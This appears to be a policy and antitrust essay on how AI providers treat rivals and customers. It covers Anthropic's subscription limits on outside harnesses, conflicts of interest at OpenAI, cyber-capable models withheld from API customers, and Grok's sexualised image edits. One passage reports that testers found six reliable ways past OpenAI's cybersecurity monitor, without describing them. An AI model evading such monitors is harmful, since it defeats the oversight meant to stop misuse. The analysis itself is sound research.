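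But Claude Code can run unattended too. Another commenter in the thread regularly used up a $200 plan's limits with Claude Code's own command for repeating tasks, and the plan covered it. If Anthropic's only concern had been constant use, it would have metered that as well, as it nearly did in June. Anthropic also said more plainly in its email that it had to "prioritize our customers using our core products". By November it no longer applied the five-hour limit to verified Ultra subscribers, which suggests that capacity was less constrained. Outside harnesses still had no general right to use the plans.

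### Could an equally efficient rival match the plan?

The usual test for a margin squeeze treats the provider's own application as a separate company that buys its input at the wholesale price. If Claude Code paid API prices for a subscriber who uses $1,500 worth of tokens, it would collect $200 and lose $1,300 before any other expenses. Even with the 30% discount on prepaid usage, the tokens would cost $1,050. No rival paying these prices could match the plan for this customer without losing money, however good its software.

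A fair test has to include light users too, since a rival could also sell a flat $200 plan and average out its costs. Suppose one subscriber in ten uses $1,500 worth of tokens and the other nine use $50 each. The average is $195, which leaves the rival $5 per subscriber to cover everything else. If only one in twenty is a heavy user, the average falls to $122.50 and the rival has $77.50 left. Only Anthropic knows the real distribution of usage, so outsiders can show a squeeze on heavy users but can't show whether one exists for the plan as a whole.

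The margin-squeeze test also fits Cursor better than OpenClaw. OpenClaw is free and its users buy their own tokens, so it can lose users but has no margin to squeeze. Cursor buys tokens from Anthropic and sells subscriptions that compete with Claude Code. It may have a private discount, which would leave it better off than if it paid the published prices.

### What the law says about a squeeze

American law has offered very little help since *linkLine*, a case in which small Californian internet providers complained that AT&T charged them too much for wholesale access to its telephone lines and charged its own broadband customers too little. AT&T had no antitrust duty to supply the providers, so only a predatory retail price would have been illegal, meaning one below AT&T's own cost and likely to pay off later through higher prices.

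If running the model costs Anthropic a third of the API price, the average subscriber who uses $195 worth of tokens costs it $65. Anthropic then has $135 left from the $200 plan, while a rival that charged the same and bought the same tokens at the API price would have $5 left.

The European Union looks at the gap between the wholesale and retail prices. TeliaSonera, the former Swedish telephone monopoly, sold competitors access to its broadband network and sold broadband to households. In 2011 the Court of Justice held that a dominant firm abuses its position if that gap is negative or too small to cover the firm's own costs of serving retail customers, and if the pricing could keep out equally efficient competitors. A competitor doesn't have to prove that the wholesale price is excessive or the retail price predatory, and the rule applies even if the firm has no regulatory duty to supply.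 The firm can defend its pricing by showing that the benefits to consumers outweigh the harm.

A negative gap makes harm to competition likely under this ruling, so the $1,500 customer would be useful evidence. But the complainant would also have to prove dominance and show that competitors could be excluded. The Forrester analyst switched OpenClaw from Claude to Kimi 2.5, a Chinese model, and cut its cost about twentyfold, while keeping Claude Max for serious coding. An assistant that can change models this easily is hard to exclude, but coding tools whose users insist on Claude are more vulnerable.

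### Whether rivals have a claim to the discount

Anthropic's best defence is that it need not open a subsidised plan to rivals. It funds the discount to attract people to its own products, and anyone who prefers another harness can still buy the model at the published price. If the law made Anthropic extend the discount to every harness, it would probably raise the fee or cut the limits, so ordinary subscribers would pay more or get less usage because other people run agents round the clock.

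This convincingly answers the claim that OpenClaw's users were entitled to the plan, but it is less convincing as an answer to a margin squeeze. A squeezed competitor needs a workable gap between the API price and the subscription price, not access to the plan. Anthropic could create that gap by lowering the API price or by metering heavy use in its own tools too. Avoiding a double markup justifies some difference in price, but Anthropic could also avoid it by charging outside developers a fixed fee plus low usage prices, with limits suited to heavy use.

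### What the timing suggests

On February 14, 2026, Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI, which promised to keep supporting OpenClaw through an open-source foundation. Seven weeks later, Anthropic named OpenClaw as the first target of its new rule. Steinberger and the investor Dave Morin asked Anthropic to reconsider and say they got only a week's delay.

The main evidence against retaliation is that Anthropic imposed the January blocks five weeks before Steinberger's announcement and also applied them to harnesses that had nothing to do with him. His move therefore can't have caused the policy. It may have influenced Anthropic's decision to start with OpenClaw in April, but OpenClaw was also the most popular outside harness, so a company trying to save capacity would have started there anyway.

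Steinberger also accused Anthropic of copying popular features into its "closed harness" before locking out open source. The copying claim has some support. The programmer Simon Willison compared Claude Code's new remote control with one of OpenClaw's big selling points, the ability to run a computer from a phone. He named scheduled tasks as the other "killer feature" of such tools, and Anthropic announced those for Cowork, its general-purpose agent, the same day. These similarities show that by April OpenClaw competed directly with products Anthropic sold under the same subscription, but they don't prove copying, since both features are fairly obvious steps for an agent.

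## Investments in customers and seats on their boards

A provider that owns part of a customer, or has an executive on its board, is tempted to treat that customer too well, whereas Windsurf and OpenClaw lost out because a provider had reasons to treat them badly. This favoritism hurts the customer's competitors, who may never learn that the customer got a model earlier. OpenAI's ties of this kind are unusually well documented because it has had a venture fund since 2021 and a lawsuit exposed its chief executive's personal investments.

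### Who owned the OpenAI Startup Fund

OpenAI announced the fund in May 2021, with $100 million for young AI companies. Sam Altman said it would probably back no more than ten (AIwire, 2021), but Clark later counted at least 16 in *OpenAI Dangles Perks and Early Access to Win Investments in AI Startups*. They include Harvey in legal work, Speak in language teaching and Ambience, which drafts doctors' notes. The fund also led the $8 million seed round of Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, in October 2023.

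OpenAI didn't own the OpenAI Startup Fund. Reuters' *OpenAI removes Sam Altman's ownership of its Startup Fund* (2024) reports that Altman raised the money from outside investors, and that he owned and controlled the fund until a change that OpenAI disclosed in a filing of March 29, 2024. OpenAI said his control was a temporary measure to get the fund running quickly, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman has handed over control of OpenAI startup fund*. Ian Hathaway, who had co-managed the fund since 2021, took over when it had more than $325 million in gross assets. Helen Toner, who had left OpenAI's board after it briefly fired Altman in 2023, said in May 2024 that he hadn't told the board he owned the fund.

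Ramzanali and Rajan argue that the 2021 fund's stake in Harvey gives OpenAI an incentive to favour Harvey. But most of the fund's gains presumably go to Microsoft and the other outside investors, so OpenAI had much less to gain than if it had bought the shares itself. It still had indirect reasons to help Harvey, since those investors were its business partners and the fund carried its name.

The argument fits a newer fund better. Everything Startups' directory entry *OpenAI Startup Fund* cites reports from August 2026 of a second fund of $400 million, with OpenAI as the only investor. If the reports are right, OpenAI now has a direct stake in the companies it backs, and even a small stake is enough to sway decisions about scarce capacity.

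### What the fund promised its companies

The fund openly offered its companies better access. At the launch, Altman said that they would get "early access to future OpenAI systems", discounts on Microsoft's Azure cloud and help from OpenAI's staff. OpenAI repeated the promise of early access on the fund's web page in autumn 2022, a few months before it released GPT-4.

OpenAI's written promise is the most direct evidence that a stake in a customer can bring that customer better access. The value of the promise depends on which other companies also got early access. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it named Duolingo, Morgan Stanley and Khan Academy among the organisations already using it. Two weeks earlier, Casetext, a competitor of Harvey's that OpenAI's fund hadn't backed, had launched a legal assistant built on the model.

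So Harvey was not the only legal technology company with early access. But Casetext had been selling legal research software for years, while Harvey was a new company with almost no customers when the fund invested. The right comparison would be a legal start-up without the fund's money, which probably didn't know that others had early access.

The evidence on prices is more mixed. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through Azure, so Azure credits can work as a discount on tokens. However, Microsoft also gives credits to start-ups unconnected to the fund, and OpenAI advertises credits and dedicated support to founders generally. MENA Startup Digest's *OpenAI for Startups Program Offers Tools, Resources, and Community for AI Innovators* lists free API credits, higher rate limits and sessions with OpenAI engineers for venture-backed start-ups. Access to these perks depends more on having venture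 capital than on having OpenAI as an investor. The fund's published promise didn't mention cheaper tokens or more lenient enforcement of usage policy, though a private contract could include either.

Microsoft's venture fund, M12, is a useful comparison for access to computing capacity. In late 2023, Microsoft gave M12's companies and Y Combinator start-ups access to dedicated AI computing clusters, according to its *Startups to access high performance Azure infrastructure, accelerating AI breakthroughs*. It later extended the offer to founders connected with the OpenAI Startup Fund and six other backers. Microsoft seems to have relied on well-known investors to identify promising start-ups, and it included its own fund from the start. Start-ups without a listed investor did not get the offer, even if their products were good.

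Anthropic has a looser arrangement with Menlo Ventures, which launched the $100 million Anthology Fund with it in 2024. Menlo supplies the money and Anthropic contributes credits for its models, so Anthropic doesn't need to own any of the start-ups the fund backs. Menlo owns shares in both Anthropic and the start-ups, so it would gain if Anthropic favoured those start-ups.

An investment from the fund didn't tie a company to OpenAI. Harvey also uses other labs' models, and Cursor became one of the main outlets for Claude. The investment also didn't stop OpenAI from giving notice in August 2026 that it would stop supplying Cursor. By then, however, the fund no longer had a direct stake in Cursor's maker. SpaceX had bought the company with shares two weeks earlier, so any stake the fund still held had become a stake in SpaceX.

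### Altman's own investments

In January 2026, OpenAI also invested in Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface company that Altman helped to found.

Altman's older holdings became public in May 2026, during the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, showed the court a list of nine companies in which Altman held stakes and that had done business with OpenAI. Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026) gives the value of those stakes at the end of 2025. The table shows four of the nine, plus Reddit, whose shares Altman had sold by then.

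| Company | Altman's stake | Dealings with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Helion Energy (nuclear fusion) | $1.7 billion | 2024 agreement on future electricity |
| Stripe (payments) | $633 million | Handles payments for ChatGPT and uses OpenAI's models |
| Retro Biosciences (anti-ageing drugs) | $258 million | Joint work on a biology model |
| Cerebras (AI chips) | $3.2 million | $10 billion computing deal |
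| Reddit (online forums) | Sold; over $600 million in March 2024 | May 2024 content partnership |

Altman holds no direct equity in OpenAI, so if OpenAI overpays a company in which he owns shares, he may gain from those shares without losing anything on OpenAI shares.

Most of the companies in the table sell something to OpenAI, so the main worry is the price OpenAI pays. With Retro, the worry is access to models. In January 2025 it emerged that OpenAI had built a special model, GPT-4b micro, to help Retro redesign proteins that turn ordinary cells into stem cells. OpenAI didn't put the model on general sale, so another longevity company couldn't have bought the same help. OpenAI said that no money had changed hands and that Altman had no direct part in the work, and Retro may simply have been a willing partner with the right laboratory. Still, of the holdings in the table, Retro is the one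 where an executive's stake coincides most closely with special access to a model.

### How recusal worked in practice

Recusal means staying out of a decision because of a conflict of interest. Altman, who was a director of Helion until March 2026, testified that he was "recused from it on both sides" when OpenAI and Helion made their 2024 agreement. He also testified that he had asked OpenAI's board in late 2022 to explore working with Helion, and had vouched for it as a good deal.

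Altman's recusal was looser with Reddit. Molo accused him of an "obvious conflict" in leading the negotiations over the content partnership. Altman answered that other people were in the room with him and that the board was to approve the final terms. He called this a standard corporate recusal, which is an odd use of the word for someone who took part in the negotiations. A board that sees only the final terms can reject a bad deal, but it can't easily tell whether someone without Reddit shares would have negotiated a better one.

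On May 8, the House Oversight Committee (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, wrote to Altman about his reported proposal that OpenAI invest roughly $500 million in Helion. The deal would have valued Helion at about $35 billion, more than six times its earlier valuation. A proportional increase in Altman's stake would have raised it from $1.7 billion to about $11 billion on paper. Some OpenAI employees reportedly stayed out of the internal chat channel about the proposal because they feared their comments might end up in court.

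Recusal also works only if the people who take over the decision are independent. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, disclosed at the trial that he owns stakes in Cerebras and Helion. The court also heard that Altman had given him a share of the family office that manages Altman's money. The American Bazaar quotes an email in which Jared Birchall, who runs Musk's family office, suggested that Brockman would have "a greater allegiance to Sam as a result". Brockman said he wouldn't put it quite like that. Still, if Altman had left a decision on Helion to Brockman, another executive with a stake in the company would have made it.

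After Altman's return in 2023, OpenAI's new board set up an audit committee to review directors' and officers' conflicts of interest. The House Oversight Committee said OpenAI hadn't disclosed any details of that work, and asked for a briefing and the company's conflict-of-interest policies back to 2015. Ten Republican state attorneys general separately asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to scrutinise OpenAI's documents before its planned share sale. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's personal investments face political scrutiny ahead of OpenAI's planned IPO* reports that they were concerned about state pension funds and small investors, who would own OpenAI shares through index funds.

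OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, testified that Altman had been "forthright" with the directors, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Nobody has more to lose than OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (2026). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the advisory jury's verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, as KTVU's *Live updates* reports. The jury had decided that Musk sued too late, so the verdict doesn't settle whether Altman's dealings were proper.

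### Directors who also run or advise customers

Taylor also has a conflict of interest, because he co-founded and runs Sierra, which sells AI agents for customer service. He told Fortune (2024) that Sierra was a customer of OpenAI and several other providers, and that he didn't see Sierra and OpenAI as direct competitors. He said he could recuse himself "whenever there is a potential for overlap".

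That was a reasonable answer in February 2024, but OpenAI has since built a platform for business agents, which a third of the companies in Marshall's survey named as their main one. Sierra has also become much more valuable. YesPress' *Bret Taylor*, an online profile, puts its value at $15.8 billion in May 2026 and Taylor's share at about a quarter, worth nearly $4 billion. If he applied his own standard strictly, he would now have to leave the room whenever OpenAI's board discussed agents, and arguably when it discussed API prices or release dates. Having to leave that often would make it hard for him to chair the board.

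Reid Hoffman resigned from OpenAI's board in March 2023 to avoid the appearance of a conflict, because he and his venture firm, Greylock, were investing in AI companies that might use OpenAI's models.

Mike Krieger, Anthropic's chief product officer, also resigned, but much closer to when the companies began competing. He had joined Figma's board less than a year earlier, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic CPO Mike Krieger resigned from Figma's board* (2026). Figma, which makes software for designing apps and websites, was a close partner of Anthropic and had built Claude into its products. Krieger left on April 14, 2026, the same day The Information reported that Anthropic's next model would come with competing design tools, according to *Anthropic CPO leaves Figma's board*. Anthropic released Claude Design three days later. Figma stated in its filing that he did not leave because of a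 disagreement, according to Esther (2026), in *Mike Krieger Exits Figma Board as Anthropic Targets the Canvas*.

American law would probably have forced Krieger out eventually. Section 8 of the Clayton Act, an antitrust statute from 1914, bars one person from being a director or officer of two competing companies above a certain size. If the companies start competing after the appointment, the person has a year to leave. But the ban does not apply when the competing products bring in less than 2% of either company's sales. A provider with $30 billion in sales could therefore sell almost $600 million worth of a rival product and still share a director with the start-up it competes with.

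### What a director or supplier can learn

Recusal keeps a conflicted director from voting, but the director still knows what they learned earlier, which usually includes product plans, detailed revenue figures and possible acquisitions. Anthropic presumably started work on Claude Design well before April, so Krieger may have owed Figma a duty of loyalty while his employer was preparing to compete with it. The dates don't show that he passed on confidential information or failed to recuse himself when he should have. He had a duty to keep Figma's secrets, but an outsider can't tell whether a product decision at Anthropic drew on them or on Figma's public website.

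Founders who seek money from a provider face a similar risk. According to OpenAI's 2022 page, the Startup Fund's team included members of OpenAI's leadership and technical staff. Venture investors rarely sign confidentiality agreements before a pitch. A founder could have shown a business plan to people who also worked on OpenAI's products, and then been turned down by the fund.

A provider can learn still more as a supplier, because every API request carries the developer's hidden instructions, the user's question and any attached documents. Developers who pay for fine-tuning also hand over training data. The provider could train its models on this material, read it to see how a successful product works, or just count the requests.

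Contracts deal most clearly with training. OpenAI stopped training on API data by default in March 2023, and Anthropic's 2025 commercial terms ruled it out. Google's 2025 Gemini API terms did the same for paid use, but let Google use prompts from the free version to improve its products. Providers commonly keep prompts and replies for a limited period, often 30 days, to check for abuse, though some customers can arrange for them to keep nothing. Customers seem to care about data retention. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions retention problems with the Fable model when discussing Anthropic's disappointing third quarter.

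A provider that promises not to train on its customers' data can still use the data in other ways. In September 2025 Anthropic published an analysis of a million API transcripts, which an automated system had sorted by task to show what businesses do with Claude. Anthropic released only aggregate results, which any competitor could read, so this wasn't misuse. But it shows how much a provider can learn about its customers' markets without breaking such a promise.

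Billing records can be nearly as useful, because they show which customers are growing fast. If a provider launches a medical product, start-ups that already sell medical products built on its model may suspect that it used their data. The launch alone proves little, because the provider could have spotted the same market in the trade press. Regulators investigating Amazon's use of sellers' data could demand internal records, but a developer usually has only the contract and can't check who looked at its account.

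## New models withheld from outsiders on safety grounds

Whenever a provider finishes a new model, its own product teams can use it before any customer can. In late 2025 and 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic lengthened that head start for several models, saying that the models' hacking skills would be dangerous in the wrong hands. Even if that is true, the delay can help the provider, because competing coding tools and security companies have to use an older model in the meantime.

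Delaying competitors' access to a new model loses the provider as little revenue as slowing their replies, because they keep buying the older model. Customers notice a delay but not subtle throttling, though they will probably resent the delay less if they believe it protects the public.

### Codex before the API

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in Codex to people with paid ChatGPT plans, but developers who bought API access had to wait. According to *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (OpenAI, 2026), this was the first model that OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules on which capabilities are dangerous and what safeguards they require. OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model could carry out a cyberattack from start to finish, and described its approach as precautionary. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI's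 new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*, adds the more specific reason that full API access would have let customers automate the model at scale.

OpenAI made the model available through its API on February 24, 19 days after launch, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. GitHub (2026) began offering the model in Copilot on February 9, four days after launch. Coding tools that relied on the open API and had no separate arrangement with OpenAI had to wait the full 19 days.

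The exception for Copilot could be favouritism, because Microsoft owns Copilot and is a major investor in OpenAI. There could also be safety reasons for it, since Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models on its own cloud and Copilot's users sign in with GitHub accounts, which makes misuse easier to trace. The exception was favouritism only if OpenAI refused the same terms to a comparable tool, such as Cursor, that could identify its users equally well.

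OpenAI's other releases help to test the safety reason.

| Model | OpenAI's cybersecurity rating | In Codex or ChatGPT | In the API | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Below High | December 18, 2025 | January 14, 2026 | 27 days |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | High | February 5, 2026 | February 24, 2026 | 19 days |
| GPT-5.4 | High | March 5, 2026 | March 5, 2026 | None |
| GPT-5.5 | High | April 23, 2026 | April 24, 2026 | 1 day |
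| GPT-6 Astra | Critical | Early September 2026 | September 3, 2026 | None |

Outsiders' waits for new models got shorter as OpenAI's risk ratings rose, so danger alone doesn't explain how long they waited. The longest wait was for a model rated below High, not for Astra, the first model to be rated Critical. The best innocent explanation is that OpenAI had to build safeguards for the API once and could then adapt them for later models. This is consistent with OpenAI's statement, when it launched GPT-5.2-Codex, that it was planning its releases with "future capability growth in mind". But the statement would also be consistent with OpenAI preferring to launch coding models in its own coding product and using safety to justify it.

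The dates can't show which explanation is right for the first two models, but they count against a lasting policy of favouring Codex, because a provider with such a policy would delay its best models the longest. OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 without API access, saying that API deployments "require different safeguards". The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* called the missing API a meaningful delay for businesses that build on it, but the delay lasted one day. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) quotes Michael Truell of Cursor praising the model, so Cursor had evidently tried it before the public did.

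OpenAI slowed the release of Astra to do more safety testing, then gave the model first to approved security organisations, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). ChatGPT subscribers and API developers got access next, at the same time. Cursor did not, because OpenAI had already decided, partly for a separate safety reason, not to supply it with new models.

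### What OpenAI can see in Codex

Safeguards are easier to run in a provider's own product. According to OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.3-Codex, users of OpenAI's own products must log in, and a fast classifier flags anything related to cybersecurity. A slower reasoning model then judges how risky the flagged content is. OpenAI can send a risky request to a weaker model, count strikes against the account, and require frequent users of risky functions to prove their identity.

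In the API, all the users of an outside tool can look like one customer. Suppose 50,000 programmers use a coding assistant and five of them try to break into other people's computers. If OpenAI suspends the company that makes the assistant, it also cuts off 49,995 people who did nothing wrong. To avoid this, the assistant can attach a safety identifier to each request, a code that shows which user sent it. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns that an entire organisation may temporarily lose access if it doesn't send these codes. With them, OpenAI can suspend only the user who sent the suspicious requests, after warnings and a human review.

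False alarms are another reason to start with individual accounts. On a deliberately hard test, the monitor caught 89% of the replies that experts considered risky, but only 24% of the replies it flagged were risky. In Codex, a false alarm inconveniences one person, whereas a busy coding assistant without user identifiers could lose service for all its users because a few of them were doing ordinary security work.

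OpenAI also can't review past activity by API customers who have arranged for it to keep no data. For GPT-5.5, it arranged for customers with a lot of security-related traffic either to let it keep the most worrying material or to share what they learned about threats.

These are good reasons to ask more of outside developers, but they don't justify making all of them wait. OpenAI could have admitted any developer that identified its users and accepted monitoring, and Copilot's early start suggests that at least one outsider could be ready within days.

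OpenAI didn't require Codex to be secure before launch, either. Before the release, hired testers found six methods that reliably got past the monitor, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found another in about ten hours. OpenAI released the model in Codex anyway because it expected to detect and punish people who used such methods. That decision was defensible, but it means OpenAI's actual requirement for its own product was being able to trace misuse to a person, which an outside tool could also have met.

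### Project Glasswing

Anthropic went much further with Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it judged better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. On April 7, 2026, it announced that it wouldn't put the model on general sale. *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners that would use the model for defence. Three run large clouds (Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft) and two design chips (Nvidia and Broadcom). The others were Apple, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits, or about $2 million each if shared evenly. After that, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times the list price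 of Claude Opus 4.7.

At least five of the eleven organizations Anthropic chose had invested in it or agreed to do so: Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Cisco. The first four also supply it with computing power or chips. Broadcom helps make the Google chips that Anthropic uses, so at least six of the eleven had a financial tie to Anthropic.

That overlap is weaker evidence of favouritism than it looks, because much of the world's software runs on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's systems, and a neutral committee would have picked many of the same names. Anthropic also admitted competitors, including Google, which trains models that compete with Claude, and CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security software. Smaller security companies lost out because they had to compete with CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks without the model.

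The restriction also affected developers outside security. Mythos Preview had the highest scores of any model so far on a range of coding tasks, but the partners received it for security work. Companies that make coding tools couldn't offer it to their users, while Anthropic's engineers could presumably use it for anything, including improving Claude Code.

Capacity may also have played a part. Anthropic had stopped covering OpenClaw under its subscriptions three days earlier because its servers were under strain, and such a high-priced model is presumably expensive to run. Anthropic would have had a practical reason to limit the number of users even if the model had posed no danger.

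Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations on June 2, each of which first had to meet its security requirements, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). A week later, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying for access, and that Anthropic was working on a formal programme but gave no timeline. The lobbying shows that firms expected the model to matter, but not that Anthropic kept anyone out to protect its own products, since outsiders couldn't tell a firm rejected for that reason from one whose application Anthropic hadn't reached.

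The US government also limited access to the successor model, Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, export controls made the model unavailable for a time, and Anthropic then restored it for a set of American organisations with the government's approval. If a foreign security firm had no access that summer, Anthropic's commercial interests were probably not the cause.

### Trusted access at OpenAI

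OpenAI has relied more on having users apply for access. It launched Trusted Access for Cyber alongside GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. Individuals verify their identity, companies can apply for their staff, and approved users get fewer refusals when they test systems for weaknesses or study malicious software. OpenAI listed the kinds of work that qualify and still blocks attacks on other people's systems. It said it didn't want to "centrally decide who is allowed to defend themselves".

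The scheme has become more selective as the models have improved. In August OpenAI divided it into two tiers under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue covers most defensive work with general models, while Daybreak Red gives separately approved users access to models trained for security testing. OpenAI added GPT-6 Cyber to the scheme in November, according to its *Changelog*.

Microsoft, Nvidia and other investors in OpenAI may well take part, but people and companies join by applying, so a list of prominent partners would be weak evidence of how OpenAI treats everyone else. A better test would be to compare how often and how quickly OpenAI approves similar applicants with and without ties to it, but only OpenAI has those figures.

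### The providers' own security products

Both companies sell products that compete with the firms whose applications for access they judge. OpenAI's is Codex Security, which began with Aardvark, an agent that looks for software flaws. In a single announcement, OpenAI expanded Aardvark's private trial and kept GPT-5.3-Codex out of the API because of the hacking risk. TestingCatalog reports that in June OpenAI released the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber to verified defenders and promoted Codex Security alongside it.

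ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, reports that Anthropic widened access to the security skills of Mythos 5 in August 2026. The company did this through products made by selected security partners, through its own Claude Security product, and through its Cyber Verification Program, which vets professionals. A business that wanted those skills in a finished product could buy them from Anthropic or from a partner Anthropic had chosen. A security firm outside that group had a harder time competing with either.

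The people who assess a security firm's application for access work for one of its competitors, and the application may reveal what the firm plans to build. None of this shows that the products influenced the safety decisions.

### The case for a small first circle

The danger is real. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in an operating system known for its security. Its maintainers have since fixed the flaw, which confirms the finding better than a company's own test scores would. By June, the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

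Official testers have also confirmed some of this. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation used GPT-5.3-Codex, a weaker model, to find previously unknown bugs in real software. The model succeeded in 12 of OpenAI's 15 simulated attacks on computer networks, up from eight for GPT-5.2-Codex, but it solved none of the problems in a harder set from Irregular, an outside security lab. The case for caution was therefore weaker for the February delay than for Mythos or Astra.

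Starting with large software makers also makes sense if the aim is to fix flaws before attackers find them, because fixing a flaw in a widely used operating system protects far more people than fixing one in a small company's website.

Keeping the group small lowers the risk of a leak, since someone could steal access from any member. For example, if each organisation had a 0.5% chance per month of losing control of its access, the chance of at least one leak in a month would be 22% with 50 members (1 - 0.995⁵⁰) and 63% with 200. A provider that cared only about safety would have good reason to admit members slowly and to demand strong security from each one.

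OpenAI's behaviour supports the argument that Anthropic limited Mythos for genuine safety reasons. According to AppSec Santa (2026), a trade newsletter, OpenAI restricted GPT-5.4-Cyber to verified defenders on April 30, and TechCrunch noted in its headline that OpenAI had earlier criticised Anthropic for doing the same with Mythos. As a competitor, OpenAI had a strong incentive to expose a false safety excuse by selling its own model freely, but it didn't. However, both companies sell security products and could gain from the same restriction, which weakens the argument.

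### Signs of a commercial motive

A safety reason is more convincing when the restriction covers only what is dangerous. The February delay kept a whole coding model from API customers, most of whom had no interest in hacking. By April OpenAI sold access to customers outside its vetted programme and blocked only their riskiest requests. Anthropic said in April that it would test new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model before offering anything like Mythos widely, and in June it released Fable 5, which diverts risky security requests. Anthropic admitted that this would catch some legitimate work. Both companies kept to their stated reasons and narrowed the restrictions once they had filters.

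At first, OpenAI did better than Anthropic at publishing its criteria. Anthropic explained the purpose of Glasswing, but a small security firm couldn't have told from the April announcement whether it would qualify for Mythos. Anthropic had a separate verification programme for Opus and Sonnet. AppSec Santa counted three companies admitted to it by late May, and its author had an application pending. In October, Anthropic added Mythos to that programme and divided the programme into three levels, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. Independent researchers can apply for the lowest level, and organisations with API or Enterprise accounts can apply for any. A firm that only qualified then was six months behind the first partners.

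Competitors can qualify for these programmes. Escape, which sells automated security testing, announced that it had joined both Anthropic's and OpenAI's within days. *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic also admitted ArmorCode, another security company. Successful applicants have an interest in praising the programmes, but the fact that they were admitted is hard to reconcile with a policy of shutting out security firms.

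The terms of approval matter as much as who gets it. ArmorCode's own research and engineering teams received access. OpenAI's approvals apply to a particular person or service, project, model and product, so a vendor can't assume that its customers may use the same capabilities through its software. OpenAI's biology model, GPT-6 Rosalind, is available to approved organisations only for internal research. This limit helps OpenAI know who is using a dangerous model, but it also keeps start-ups from selling products built on it. If OpenAI's own product offered those capabilities to customers, the limit would be hard to justify on safety grounds unless vendors could get approval to do the same under equal monitoring.

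Anthropic picked the first Mythos partners privately, so outsiders can't check whether a firm that had a product competing with Claude Security and no investment in Anthropic had the same chance of being chosen as other firms. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might be the best long-term home for large security projects of this kind, but in August it was still reviewing verification applications itself.

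## Grok on X and Google's stake in Character.AI: safety enforcement close to home

A provider that is strict about releasing new models to outsiders may still be lenient with products it owns. If a small developer's app produces illegal images, the provider can suspend the developer and lose one customer, but if its own app does so, it has to restrict its own product. Two cases bear on whether providers are slower to act against products they have a stake in. One is Grok, a chatbot whose maker also owns the social network X. The other is Character.AI, which Google supplied with computing power and later paid billions of dollars for its technology and staff.

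### How Grok's images spread

Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok and has owned X since March 2025. Users can tag Grok's account under anybody's post, and it replies in public. In December 2025 xAI gave this account the ability to edit photos, so a stranger could reply to a woman's picture with a request to put her in a bikini, and everyone reading the thread would see the result. A single reply on X replaced the four steps that *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) describes: finding a tool, getting a photo, generating the image in private and posting it somewhere.

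Requests to Grok surged on December 31, when Musk shared a picture it had made of him in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images over the next nine days, up from about 312,000 in the nine days before. In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) used one AI model to find women and another to find sexual content in 525,000 of the images, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that Musk has sued, classified a random sample of 20,000 images and estimated that 65%, or about three million, were sexualised, including images of men and children.

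Neither figure is a count of real people undressed without their consent, because the Center treated swimwear as sexual and some of the images probably showed invented people or the users themselves. Its estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children rests on 101 images in the sample, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 18,000 to 28,000. It is also hard to judge the age of a person in a generated picture. But even 18,000 such images in eleven days would be appalling.

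### The policy and what X allowed

The usage policy of xAI (2025), which took effect in January 2025, covered consumers, developers and businesses. It barred the sexualisation of children, pornographic depictions of people's likenesses and violations of privacy. Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026) reported on January 2 that Grok had published images of minors in minimal clothing, in apparent violation of the policy, and that the images later came down. An image of an adult in a bikini was a harder case because "pornographic" doesn't obviously cover it, although a woman who never agreed to the picture could reasonably call it a violation of her privacy.

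X and xAI restricted the feature in stages.

| Date in 2026 | Restriction | What remained possible |
|---|---|---|
| January 8 | Only paying subscribers could make images with Grok on X | Subscribers could still undress people, and the Grok app and website stayed open |
| January 14 | Grok's account on X stopped editing real people into revealing clothing, and X blocked users from generating such images where they were illegal | Grok still made pictures of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and the app still allowed sexual images |
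| By August 14 | The usage policy expressly banned "undressing or nudifying real persons" | |

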